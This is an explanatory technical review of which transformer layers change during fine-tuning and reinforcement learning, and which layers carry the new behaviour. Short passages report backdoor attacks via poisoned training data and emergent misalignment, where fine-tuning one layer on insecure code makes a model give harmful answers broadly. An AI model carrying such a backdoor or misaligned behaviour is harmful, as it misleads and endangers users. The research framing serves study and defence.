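Because the residual stream carries differences upwards from lower layers, growth with depth doesn't require larger changes in the later layers.

Take a model with ten layers. Suppose fine-tuning changes what each layer adds to the stream by a vector of length 0.1, and that later layers do not respond to the altered input. If all ten vectors point the same way, the difference from the base model is 0.1 after layer 1 and 1.0 after layer 10. If they are all perpendicular to one another, Pythagoras's theorem gives a length of $0.1\sqrt{\ell}$ after layer $\ell$, which reaches 0.32. Now let each layer respond to the difference it receives by adding 5% more in the same direction:

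$$\delta_\ell = 1.05\,\delta_{\ell-1} + 0.1$$

The difference then reaches 1.26 at the top.

| After layer | Same direction | Perpendicular | Same direction, with 5% amplification | Perpendicular, relative to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.082 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.26 | 0.095 |

The last column is the most relevant to the published measurements, because CKA and Procrustes distance both correct for the overall size of the representations. The stream also grows as layers add to it. If it starts with length 1 and each layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 1, its length after layer $\ell$ is $\sqrt{\ell+1}$. The relative difference still rises with depth, but after the first layer it is already three quarters of its final value.

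In OLMo2-32B, $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ stays below 0.02 for the first 56 layers, then rises to about 0.06 by the end of the next eight. Equal changes in each layer that merely added up would instead produce a gradual rise, fastest near the input. So either the late layers' own weights change more, or the late layers strongly amplify differences from earlier layers.

### Whether training pushes harder near the output

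Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. The calculation starts at the output and works backwards. Merchant and colleagues suggested that the layers closest to the loss changed most because the gradient might shrink as it moves back through the model, and *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* suggests the same explanation for OLMo2. Residual connections make this explanation less certain, because they give the gradient a direct path to earlier layers.

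As before, $f_\ell$ is everything that layer $\ell$ adds to the stream. If $J_\ell$ is the matrix of its derivatives with respect to $h_{\ell-1}$, the layer multiplies a small change in $h_{\ell-1}$ by $I + J_\ell$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ at layer $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_k} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_L}\,(I+J_L)(I+J_{L-1})\cdots(I+J_{k+1})$$

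and the gradient for the layer's own parameters $\theta_k$ is this vector times $\partial f_k/\partial\theta_k$. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term that is just $I$, plus terms that pass through one or more layers. The $I$ term delivers the gradient at the output to every layer at full strength.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect of residual connections. In a ten-layer stack, the gradient passes through nine factors on its way to layer 1. Without residual connections, it would shrink to 0.2% of its size if each $J$ were 0.5. With residual connections, it grows by 55% if each $J$ is 0.05 and shrinks by 37% if each $J$ is −0.05. Whether the gradient grows or shrinks depends on the model, and *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) cautions that the algebra alone sets no upper or lower limit on its size.

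The position of layer normalisation also matters. BERT normalises the stream after each addition (post-norm), which multiplies every bracket by another matrix and leaves no plain $I$ term. Most current language models are pre-norm, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). They normalise only the input to each block and leave the main path alone. *Peri-LN* (2025) measured gradients during pretraining and found that they shrank towards the input in post-norm models late in training, but grew towards the input in pre-norm models at the start of training. Fading gradients are therefore a plausible explanation for why the last layers change most in BERT, but a doubtful one for most newer models, though gradients may behave differently during fine-tuning.

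Even a real difference in gradient size need not lead to a difference in weight change. Most language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which change each parameter by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat v$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. If one layer's gradients are 100 times smaller than another's, then $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ are both 100 times smaller and the ratio is the same. A parameter whose gradient is always 0.01 and one whose gradient is always 0.0001 both move by about $\eta$ per step, as long as $\epsilon$ is much smaller than either.

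Adam still moves a parameter further when its gradients agree in sign. If a gradient keeps changing sign, $\hat m$ averages out near zero while $\hat v$ does not, and the parameter barely moves. Billa's measurements on BERT-base are consistent with this. The gradient that reaches the last layer is about 60 times larger for the Barlow Twins objective than for next-sentence prediction, yet next-sentence prediction gives the steeper rise with depth, 1.09 against 0.57. The Barlow Twins gradients mostly cancel, while the next-sentence gradients agree across examples because BERT's pretrained output step errs consistently in one direction, predicting that the second sentence follows the first 88% of the time when the true figure is half.

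### Equal steps at every layer

Billa tested the role of larger late updates directly with the equal-step condition, which gives every layer an update of the same relative size. If AdamW proposes an update $U_\ell$ for layer $\ell$, the rule is

$$W_\ell \leftarrow W_\ell + \frac{0.001\,\lVert W_\ell\rVert}{\lVert U_\ell\rVert}\,U_\ell$$

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If a layer has a weight norm of 50 and AdamW's update has length 0.02, the rule lengthens the update to 0.05. If another layer has a norm of 200 and an update of length 0.4, the rule shortens the update to 0.2. If larger updates near the output fully explained the upward slope, the slope should disappear under this rule.

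Billa applied the rule to five transformers. Three use the usual sequential blocks, and two use parallel blocks. Two of the four objectives are prediction tasks. One is the model's own pretraining task, and the other is a variant in which the model predicts hidden spans of text. The other two objectives, SimCSE and Barlow Twins, are contrastive. They train the model to give matching vectors to two slightly different passes over the same sentence. Each cell below gives the Procrustes slope under standard training and then under equal steps.

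| Model | Pretraining task | Hidden spans | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (sequential) | 0.265 → 0.238 | 0.234 → 0.239 | 0.546 → 0.668 | 0.639 → 0.666 |
| OPT-125M (sequential) | 0.208 → 0.296 | 0.187 → 0.385 | 0.332 → −0.233 | 0.304 → 0.348 |
| GPT-2 medium (sequential) | 0.513 → 0.605 | 0.438 → 0.595 | 0.849 → −0.006 | 0.648 → 0.384 |
| Pythia-160M (parallel) | 0.131 → 0.000 | 0.179 → 0.018 | 0.418 → −0.106 | 0.283 → −0.236 |
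| CodeGen-350M (parallel) | 0.272 → 0.160 | 0.314 → 0.162 | 0.397 → −0.146 | 0.278 → −0.159 |

With the prediction objectives, the slope persists in the sequential models and gets steeper in OPT and GPT-2. Of the parallel models, CodeGen keeps a little over half of its slope and Pythia loses nearly all of it. With SimCSE, the slope vanishes or reverses in all four left-to-right models, whether their blocks are sequential or parallel. With Barlow Twins, it reverses only in the parallel models.

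Billa's explanation for the contrastive results is that these objectives send almost no gradient to the early layers of left-to-right models, so the equal-step rule magnifies mostly noise until those layers move as far as the rest. The detailed profiles support this. Under standard training on SimCSE, OPT's Procrustes distance is 0.06 or less at every sampled depth below the final layer. Under equal steps, it is above 1.1 at all of those depths, out of a maximum of 1.41. The control has scrambled the model almost throughout, so the reversed slope is weak evidence of where SimCSE would normally act.

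Pythia's slope of zero on next-token prediction also needs qualifying, because the change varies with depth. It is 0.37 at a relative depth of 0.10, rises to 0.96 at 0.40 and falls back to 0.48 at the output. The rise and fall cancel out when a straight line is fitted.

In larger models, parallel blocks had the steeper slope instead of sequential ones. Billa repeated the next-token experiment on OPT-1.3B and Pythia-1.4B, with the same number of steps and the same effective batch size. The equal-step slope for Pythia, which uses parallel blocks, rose from zero in the small model to 0.265 in the larger one, steeper than under standard training. The slope for OPT, which uses sequential blocks, fell from 0.296 to 0.099. Billa tested only one model of each kind at each size, and the two families differ in other ways, so block design may not explain the difference in their slopes.

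The control does show that change can rise towards the output without larger updates in the late layers. Billa interprets a slope that remains under the control as a sign of structure within the model, but accumulation would also produce such a slope. Equal updates at every layer are close to the ten-layer example above, in which the difference grows with depth although no layer changes more than another. Separating these two explanations would require isolating each layer's own change, as Nuti and colleagues do.

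Several other limits affect how far the results carry:

- Billa did not test instruction tuning or training on human preferences, and every run used text from Wikipedia.
- The equal-step runs stop at 1.4 billion parameters, and at that size they cover only next-token prediction.
- The "standard" runs already favour the late layers, because each layer's learning rate is 5% lower than that of the layer above. In a 12-layer model the bottom layer learns at about 57% of the top layer's rate, and in a 24-layer model at about 31%. The equal-step runs drop this setting, so the comparison removes two things at once.
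- BERT trained for three passes over the data in the standard condition and one under equal steps.
- Equal relative steps need not have equal effects on what each layer does.

At least in BERT, the lower learning rates do not cause the last layers to change most. When every layer has the same rate, the change on masked-word prediction still rises from 0.09 near the input to 0.34 at the output, compared with 0.07 to 0.33 in the standard condition.

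### What a new task asks of the last layers

The profile varies with what the model is learning, which it should not do much if it came only from accumulation or from the way gradients travel. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT for grammatical parsing changed layers further down than fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Billa measured the difference between objectives by comparing, before any training, the gradients that each one produces at the last layer. In eight of the nine models, change tended to rise more steeply with depth for objectives further from pretraining. The exception was CodeGen, whose slopes were too similar for the ranking to mean much.

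The last layers may change most because they turn what the model has computed into the form its output needs, and a new objective often changes that form more than the content. Evidence from robotics fits this explanation. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares two versions of OpenVLA, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. One version outputs movements as discrete tokens and the other as continuous numbers. CKA between them falls to about 0.92 to 0.94 at layer 31, while the early and middle layers hardly differ. Models with the same continuous output but trained on different sets of tasks stay much closer, at 0.97 to 0.99 in the same layer and above 0.99 at layer 16. Output format therefore affected the late layers more than the choice of tasks did, although each comparison between models trained on different tasks used only 30 images.

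This is the best available explanation for the sharp late drop in models such as OLMo2-32B, because accumulation would produce a gradual rise and Adam removes much of the effect of gradient size. It is still an inference, because no experiment has trained a large instruction-tuned model with equal steps at every layer, and a late layer that amplifies differences from earlier layers could produce the same drop even if its own weights had not changed.

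### Reinforcement learning changes less, and more evenly

Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning or from objectives like those in pretraining. Reinforcement learning leaves more of the weights nearly unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, which they took to include preference methods such as DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters changed by no more than 0.00001, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning.

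In the two models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, nearly every layer and matrix had a similar share of changed parameters, so the changes were not concentrated near the output. The exception was the layer normalisation parameters, which hardly changed. The updates were also close to full rank, unlike LoRA's. When the researchers repeated the training, updating only the parameters that had changed, every weight ended up within 0.0001 of its value from the first run.

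They trace the effect mainly to the data. Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on text that it generated or already assigns high probability, so the model needs little adjustment. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers left 91% of the parameters unchanged in one case, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. If so, supervised fine-tuning on familiar text may resemble reinforcement learning more than it resembles other supervised runs.

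Number formats partly explain why the updates are sparse. Many models store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring values widens as the values grow. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) shows that a single update must exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to change the stored value. A weight of 0.5 needs a change of about 0.002, so a step of 0.000001 has no effect on it, but the same step does change a weight of 0.0001. The gradients are dense, but reinforcement learning uses learning rates so low that most single steps are too small to change the stored weights. Training that keeps a more precise copy of the weights can still add up these steps over time.

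*The Path Not Taken* (2025) counted the unchanged weights again with a test that allows for this format and still found a large difference. Between 36% and 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) used the same learning rate and amount of data for both methods, and supervised fine-tuning still changed the weights much more, so low learning rates don't fully explain the difference either.

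Studies disagree about which layers change most. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that most of the updates from reinforcement learning fall in the intermediate layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. It reports the same for supervised fine-tuning, except that the output step also changes substantially. This conflicts with the results for OLMo2-13B, where the change in weights rises steadily in the late layers, but the two studies measure different things. *Sparsity Curse* counts the parameters that changed by more than a threshold, and a layer can have fewer of these but a larger total change.

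Reinforcement learning also changes the activations less than supervised fine-tuning does. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared models that had reached similar accuracy on a new task with each method, using unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs. After reinforcement learning, the representations scored 0.94 for similarity to the base model on a variant of CKA based on each text's nearest neighbours. Supervised fine-tuning changed them more. *PRISM* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, found a CKA of almost exactly 1.0 at every layer, and attributes the representational change in its models to midtraining.

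CKA can be 1.0 even when training shifts the activations, if the shift is the same for every text, and at least one study finds small shifts that increase with depth. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracks features across 13 training checkpoints, where a feature is a direction in the activations that a separate network has learned to identify. Only about ten features changed substantially, and those that grew stronger mostly concerned formatting and the structure of step-by-step reasoning. The largest change in a feature's average activation rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27. This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning acts mainly on the last layers, because the effects of weight changes spread evenly across the layers could accumulate to produce the same rise, and the figures are not adjusted for the growth of the residual stream.

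## Which layers carry the new behaviour

Fine-tuning usually changes the layers near the output most, but the new behaviour may depend more on other layers. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) points out that a later layer may cancel even a large change. Most experiments that restore, remove or separately train layers suggest that the new behaviour depends most on the middle layers, though results differ on which ones. A few point instead to the late layers or to one of the first.

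### Attribution scores and the size of change

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* most directly compares how much each layer changes with how important it is. The researchers fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets, two for each of three tasks: judging whether a review is positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. For each layer, they measured the change in attention patterns and in CKA. They then ranked the connections in the fine-tuned model by edge attribution patching (EAP) and added up the scores of the top 400, layer by layer.

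Those 400 connections do most of the work. With all the others set to zero, the models keep at least 90% of their performance. The scores also fall in relatively few layers. The study measures this with normalised entropy:

$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p_\ell \log p_\ell$$

Here $p_\ell$ is layer $\ell$'s share of the total score. The result is 1 if every layer has an equal share and 0 if one layer has the whole score. The EAP scores give values from 0.40 to 0.74. In a 16-layer model such as Llama-3.2-1B, this would be like spreading the score evenly over three to eight layers. Attention changes are spread more evenly across layers, and the layers whose attention or representations change most do not always have the highest EAP scores.

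The study concludes that the size of a change correlates only weakly with its causal relevance, but it supports this with charts and gives no correlation coefficient across layers. The contrast in entropy also results partly from the method, because the EAP totals count only the top 400 connections, while the attention measure counts every head.

The rankings are hard to interpret. In Llama-2-7B, the two review datasets share at most 17% of their top-ranked connections, but one of them shares about 45% with a question-answering dataset. If the scores mainly reflected the task, the two review datasets should overlap more.

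In one of the study's experiments, the researchers froze the components that two tasks shared, trained the rest of the model on the first task and tested it on the second. In all nine combinations, across two models, the model did better on the second task than after ordinary full fine-tuning, with relative improvements of 2% to 84%. The 84% improvement was in translation, after training Qwen2-0.5B to answer questions.

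This is evidence that changing the shared components damages other abilities. It does not show that those components carry the new behaviour, because the experiment measured performance on the second task, not on the one the model was learning. The comparison was also with full fine-tuning, so freezing an equal number of randomly chosen components might have protected the second task too.

### Putting the old layers back

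Swapping layers tests their importance more directly. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports how swaps in OLMo2-13B changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003.

These effects are too small to show that the middle layers carry the new behaviour. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a difference of 0.003 is about 42 answers, which is less than the standard error of a single score. The study does report a similar pattern on other datasets and models. MMLU is also a poor test of this, because instruction tuning mainly teaches a model how to respond, whereas MMLU mainly tests what it knows. Swapping any block might therefore make little difference to the score.

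Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, measured the loss on the fine-tuning task instead. They took a fine-tuned model, restored the earlier weights in a small group of neighbouring layers, and recorded how much the loss rose:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(\ell) = \mathcal{L}(\text{layers } \ell-k \text{ to } \ell+k \text{ restored}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{none restored})$$

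The experiment covered five models, each fine-tuned on five datasets. Within each model, the layers ranked in a similar order whichever dataset was used. The average rank correlation between datasets ranged from 0.61 to 0.87, depending on the model.

Liu and colleagues could also predict this order before fine-tuning. They ran texts through the original model and calculated the average CKA between each layer and its neighbours:

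$$\delta^\ell = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{\substack{j=-k\\ j\neq 0}}^{k} \mathrm{CKA}\left(X^{(\ell)}, X^{(\ell+j)}\right)$$

A low value means that the representation changes quickly from layer to layer. Restoring the layers around a given point tended to raise the loss more where the value was lower, with rank correlations from −0.51 to −0.97. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the representation changes most between layers 8 and 14, at relative depths of 0.25 to 0.44, and changes little after layer 15.

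Liu and colleagues say fine-tuning modifies these layers most. However, their test measures how much the loss depends on a layer's changes, and those changes may be small. Restoring lower layers also means that more of the later layers receive altered input, and this mismatch could account for some of the extra loss.

The method predicts where a chat model will adapt during further training, but not where a base model will first learn to chat. All five models had already been through instruction tuning. For the Llama-2-7B base model, the correlations were weak, between −0.31 and 0.15.

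Two further experiments support the prediction for chat models. Liu and colleagues found that training only the five layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat with the lowest CKA scores reduced test loss faster than training the five with the highest, and came close to full fine-tuning, though the loss curves cover only the first 50 training steps. Freezing the critical layers also reduced the success of backdoor attacks by up to 40%. In these attacks, poisoned training data teaches a model to misbehave when it sees a trigger. The backdoor result is more direct evidence about a new behaviour, because the model learned the behaviour less well when those layers could not change.

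### Training only part of the stack

*A Layer-wise Analysis* also reports much larger effects from adding LoRA to only some fifths of the stack. The researchers tested OLMo2 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | Best segments, by relative depth | Best score | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.28 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
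| OLMo2-32B | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Training only the first fifth of the layers gave 0.22 on the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.25 on the 32-billion-parameter model, both below LoRA on all layers. Training only the last fifth of OLMo2-1B gave 0.135, compared with 0.19 for all layers. The late layers change most in ordinary fine-tuning, but training them alone was not enough to learn the task well.

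The result for OLMo2-7B is the strongest. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.013. A gap of 0.095 is unlikely to be chance, but gaps of 0.03 could be, especially since each model's result is the best of several combinations. The best region also varies between models. In OLMo2-7B it is the second fifth from the input, which the study calls "upper-middle", while in OLMo2-13B it covers the whole middle.

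The researchers found a similar pattern when they split OLMo2-13B more finely, into ten segments, and used a different test, ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language. Accuracy rose from 0.450 for the first segment to 0.477 for the fifth, then fell to 0.382 for the last. It was nearly flat in the middle, with less than a percentage point between the third segment and the sixth.

Training middle segments also did slightly less damage to the model's existing abilities. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 14.54 on IFEval, a set of instructions, after training middle segments and 14.70 after training all layers, a small difference of about 1%.

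### The case for the late layers

*L2-LoRA* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) argues instead that the lower layers hold most of the knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning should leave them alone. The evidence comes from causal tracing, a form of activation patching. This method adds noise to some of the input embeddings, restores the clean activation at one layer and position, and measures how far the probability of the correct answer recovers. In Llama-2-7B, restoring lower layers produced the largest recovery. In versions fine-tuned on mathematics or code, the layers with the largest effect were higher up.

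Their method, L2-LoRA, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \eta\sum_\ell \lambda_\ell\,\lVert\Delta W_\ell\rVert^2$$

The penalty $\lambda_\ell$ is strongest in the lowest third of the layers, falls along a cubic curve through the middle third, and is weakest in the top third. The lower layers can still change, but changes there must reduce the task loss more to offset the larger penalty.

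On Llama-2-7B, L2-LoRA scored 65.3% on GSM8K, compared with 60.6% for ordinary LoRA and 66.5% for full fine-tuning. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the scores were 18.1%, 16.9% and 19.8%. Zhang and colleagues took the LoRA scores from an earlier paper, so differences in training could explain part of the gain. They also did not test an equally strong penalty on every layer, so some of the benefit may come from limiting the update in general rather than in particular layers.

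The evidence that L2-LoRA preserves knowledge is weaker. After training on common-sense questions, the older Llama-7B scored 28.3% on MMLU with L2-LoRA and 23.1% with LoRA, compared with 29.8% before training. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. The original model scored barely above that, so there was little knowledge for the test to detect.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a few layers of Llama-2-7B at a time on mathematics, starting from either end of the stack. AddSub is a set of simple addition and subtraction problems:

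| Layers trained | AddSub | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 44.0% |
| Lowest 2 | 3.3% | 40.4% |
| Lowest 4 | 4.1% | 41.5% |
| Lowest 6 | 11.1% | 41.7% |
| Highest 2 | 13.4% | 43.9% |
| Highest 4 | 14.7% | 43.7% |
| Highest 6 | 17.2% | 43.9% |

Training the highest layers worked clearly better than training the lowest ones, both for learning the new task and for keeping old knowledge. But the experiment did not include training the middle layers alone, so we can't conclude that the late layers are better than the middle ones. The 7-billion-parameter model's starting score of only 3% on one-step arithmetic also suggests that it was failing partly because it didn't give its answers in the expected form. Training two layers near the output could correct that without improving its arithmetic.

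In another test, Zhang and colleagues trained each layer by itself. Training higher layers improved mathematics more and harmed other abilities less, but the gains were only about one or two percentage points. This test did include the middle layers, so its result is harder to reconcile with the OLMo2 experiments.

L2-LoRA conflicts with those experiments less than its description suggests, because its cubic penalty falls quickly with depth. If the minimum penalty is close to zero, layers at a relative depth of 0.5 receive about an eighth of the full penalty, and layers at 0.6 receive less than 1%, so the upper half of the middle is almost free to change. The conflict is over relative depths of 0.2 to 0.4, where L2-LoRA restricts change heavily but where training OLMo2-7B worked best.

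One result even favours a layer near the input. *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026) studies zeroth-order fine-tuning, which saves memory by nudging the weights at random and checking whether the loss falls, instead of calculating gradients. In Llama-2-7B, training only layer 1 scored 64.4% on WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to. Training only layer 0, 15 or 30 scored at most 39.5%, 45.2% and 53.9% respectively, even with larger nudges. A change near the input passes through more layers, which may matter more when training relies on detecting the effects of random nudges. The WSC result is weak evidence, though, because the scores are consistent with a test of 104 yes-or-no questions on which always giving the more common answer would score about 63%.

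### Where weight change tracks improvement

Training only some layers shows where a model can learn a task. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) instead let every layer change. They fine-tuned 12 base models of roughly 7 billion parameters each on ten datasets covering general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks. By varying the method, the amount of data and other settings, they produced 1,070 fine-tuned models, which they tested on 12 benchmarks.

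Weight changes were largest near the output, but their size correlated most strongly with the overall gain in accuracy at a relative depth of about 0.6, or layer 19 of 32. Weight changes at this depth were also the most similar across models. From this depth towards the output, the fine-tuned models' representations of the training texts varied along more independent directions than the base models' did.

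This is good evidence that the largest changes are not the best predictor of improvement, but weaker evidence that the changes at 0.6 cause the improvement, because the training data could affect both. Harada and colleagues found that models improved more when the base model already predicted the training text well, and such text might also produce larger changes in the middle layers.

A correlation across runs can also miss a layer that is essential every time. Suppose layer 32 changes by 2 units in every run, while layer 19 changes by 0.5 in the poor runs and by 1 in the good ones. Improvement will correlate strongly with the change in layer 19 and not at all with the change in layer 32, even though restoring layer 32 might undo the improvement in every run. Harada and colleagues would need to restore layers in their models to rule this out.

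### Layers that already mattered in the base model

Some layers matter to a fine-tuned model because they mattered before fine-tuning. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, tested four versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, a version trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, and a version trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One layer at a time, they set all the layer's weights to zero, so that the residual stream passed through it unchanged, and measured accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

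Removing layer 23 did the most damage in the Qwen models, and removing layers 15 and 18 did the most in the Llama models. The same layers were critical in all four versions, and removing them reduced accuracy by 60% to 80%. Llama's layers 15 and 18 are close to the middle, but Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers, so layer 23 is in the last fifth. Removing one of the first layers also stopped the models from writing coherent text, whereas removing layer 23 from Qwen left its language largely fluent.

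Training improved the models' mathematics, but they still depended on the same layers for it. Zeroing a layer removes what it learned in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so the experiment shows that the fine-tuned model depends on layer 23, but not whether it depends on the changes fine-tuning made there. Putting the base weights back into layer 23 would test those changes separately. If the model did mathematics just as well after this change, layer 23 would be vital to the behaviour but carry none of the improvement.

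Nepal and colleagues also tested factual recall with TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. No single layer was critical, and the largest drops were between 10% and 30%. They conclude that mathematical reasoning needs specialised layers and factual recall does not. Answer length may also explain some of the difference. If removing a layer lowers the chance of getting each step right to 85%, a one-step answer will be right 85% of the time, but an eight-step solution only 27% of the time. Slight damage to a layer could therefore cause a large drop in mathematics. But answer length would not explain why some layers matter much more than others. The small drops for factual recall may also mean that several layers can supply the same fact, so removing one would not show which layers hold it.

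In a more exploratory analysis, the researchers grouped each layer's token vectors into clusters and compared them with the clusters at the first layer. For mathematics problems, the clusters changed most around the critical layers, between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama. Liu and colleagues likewise found that a chat model's critical layers are the ones where its representation changes quickly from layer to layer. The change between neighbouring layers of one model may therefore be a better guide to a layer's importance than how much fine-tuning changes that layer.

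### When one layer is enough

Training a single layer can be enough to cause emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns something narrow and harmful, such as writing insecure code, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct by applying LoRA to just one layer.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which asks how robust the phenomenon is, uses an even smaller set-up from earlier work. It adds one LoRA adapter of rank 1 to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and freezes everything else. At rank 1, the matrix $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a^\top$. Leaving out the scaling factor, the adapter adds

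$$BAx = b\,(a^\top x)$$

to the output of its matrix for an input $x$. The expression in brackets is a single number, so the adapter always adds the same vector $b$, in larger or smaller amounts. It has no room to store separate harmful answers about medicine, money and politics. A large scaling factor, set to 256 in this case, lets this one vector have a strong effect.

Any broad change in behaviour must therefore come from how the rest of the model responds to that vector. The unaltered layers above can already produce harmful answers on many subjects, and the adapter makes them more likely to do so. The invented drug-dose model works the same way.

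These experiments show that changing one layer can be enough, although the researchers chose the layer in advance and both models had already been instruction-tuned.

### What could reconcile these results

The best layers to train may depend on what has to change. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, found this in image classifiers. They trained one block of layers at a time on a small amount of new data:

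- When the images were blurred or otherwise corrupted, training the first block worked best. On one dataset it beat full fine-tuning by almost 3 percentage points.
- When the classes stayed the same but contained new kinds of object, such as different vegetables, a middle block worked best.
- When the images stayed the same but the correct labels changed, the last layer worked best.

In each case, most of the network already suited the new data, and training only the part that needed to change left the rest intact. Lee and colleagues note that the advantage depends on having little data, since a larger dataset makes it safer to train more layers.

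If language models behave similarly, a new answer format should depend mainly on late layers, and a new way of working through problems mainly on middle ones. This would fit the AddSub results if Llama-2-7B was mostly learning how to present its answers. It would also explain why training only the last fifth of OLMo2-1B did so little for GSM8K, which requires several steps of working. But the kind of task cannot explain why L2-LoRA and the OLMo2 experiments disagree about the layers at relative depths of 0.2 to 0.4, since both involve school mathematics. Differences between the base models or their training data may be responsible.

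Studies also differ on whether a layer's importance depends on the task. *GRASS* (2026) scores layers by gradient size and finds that the ranking differs between arithmetic and common-sense reasoning, and changes during training. Liu and colleagues found similar rankings across datasets. These results are compatible because gradient size measures how strongly training is pushing a layer to change at one moment, whereas restoring a layer's old weights shows how much the finished model relies on the changes. *GRASS* cautions that its score is not a causal measure.

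A change's location includes the type of component it is in as well as its depth. Sandha and colleagues found that more than half of the change in their 120-billion-parameter coding model, by squared norm, was in the last third of the stack. Most of it was in two types of component: 52% in the input projections of Mamba layers, which do a similar job to attention, and 43% in the shared experts, which are MLPs that process every token. In the release that stores weights more coarsely, the shared experts did not change, and the gains were smaller. Sandha and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to where the format allowed weights to change. However, much less of the update survived in that release overall, so the update's smaller size could also be the reason.

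An experiment to separate these explanations would fully fine-tune copies of one base model on different things, such as an answer format, a type of reasoning and a set of new facts. Researchers would then restore the base weights in one block at a time, and separately copy each fine-tuned block into the base model. They would need blocks of equal size and a test of the specific behaviour each copy had learned. They could also restore an equal amount of weight change in each block, to separate the effect of the change's location from that of its size. If the pattern in image classifiers carries over, restoring the late layers should remove the answer format but leave most of the reasoning, and restoring the middle layers should do the reverse.

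## Evidence that languages share representations in the middle layers

A language model can answer questions in dozens of languages using the same weights. The usual account is that it does this in three stages. Early layers turn the tokens of one language into a representation of their meaning. Middle layers process that meaning in a form that is largely the same for every language. Late layers turn the result into words in the output language.

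Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, call the common form a semantic hub, after a theory that one region of the human brain combines information from sight, hearing and other sources. Their hypothesis concerns relative similarity. If $h(x)$ is the representation of an English sentence in a middle layer, $h(y)$ that of its Chinese translation and $h(u)$ that of an unrelated Chinese sentence, then

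$$\mathrm{sim}(h(x), h(y)) > \mathrm{sim}(h(x), h(u))$$

The two translations need not have identical representations, and the three-stage account does not specify whether the common form is closer to English than to other languages.

### One prompt in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that approximates the output of the model's MLPs using 30 million features. Only a few features are active on any one token, and researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

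The model processes the French prompt roughly as follows:

1. The tokenizer splits "contraire" into several tokens. Early layers put the word back together and activate features for the idea of an opposite. Other early features represent the small size that "petit" refers to.
2. In the middle layers, antonym features become active at the last position. Combined with the information about smallness, they lead to features for largeness. Part of this step runs through attention, which the method cannot trace.
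3. Features that respond to French text, such as one for an opening quotation mark in French, have meanwhile kept track of the language. Together with the largeness features, they make a French word for "large" the most likely output.

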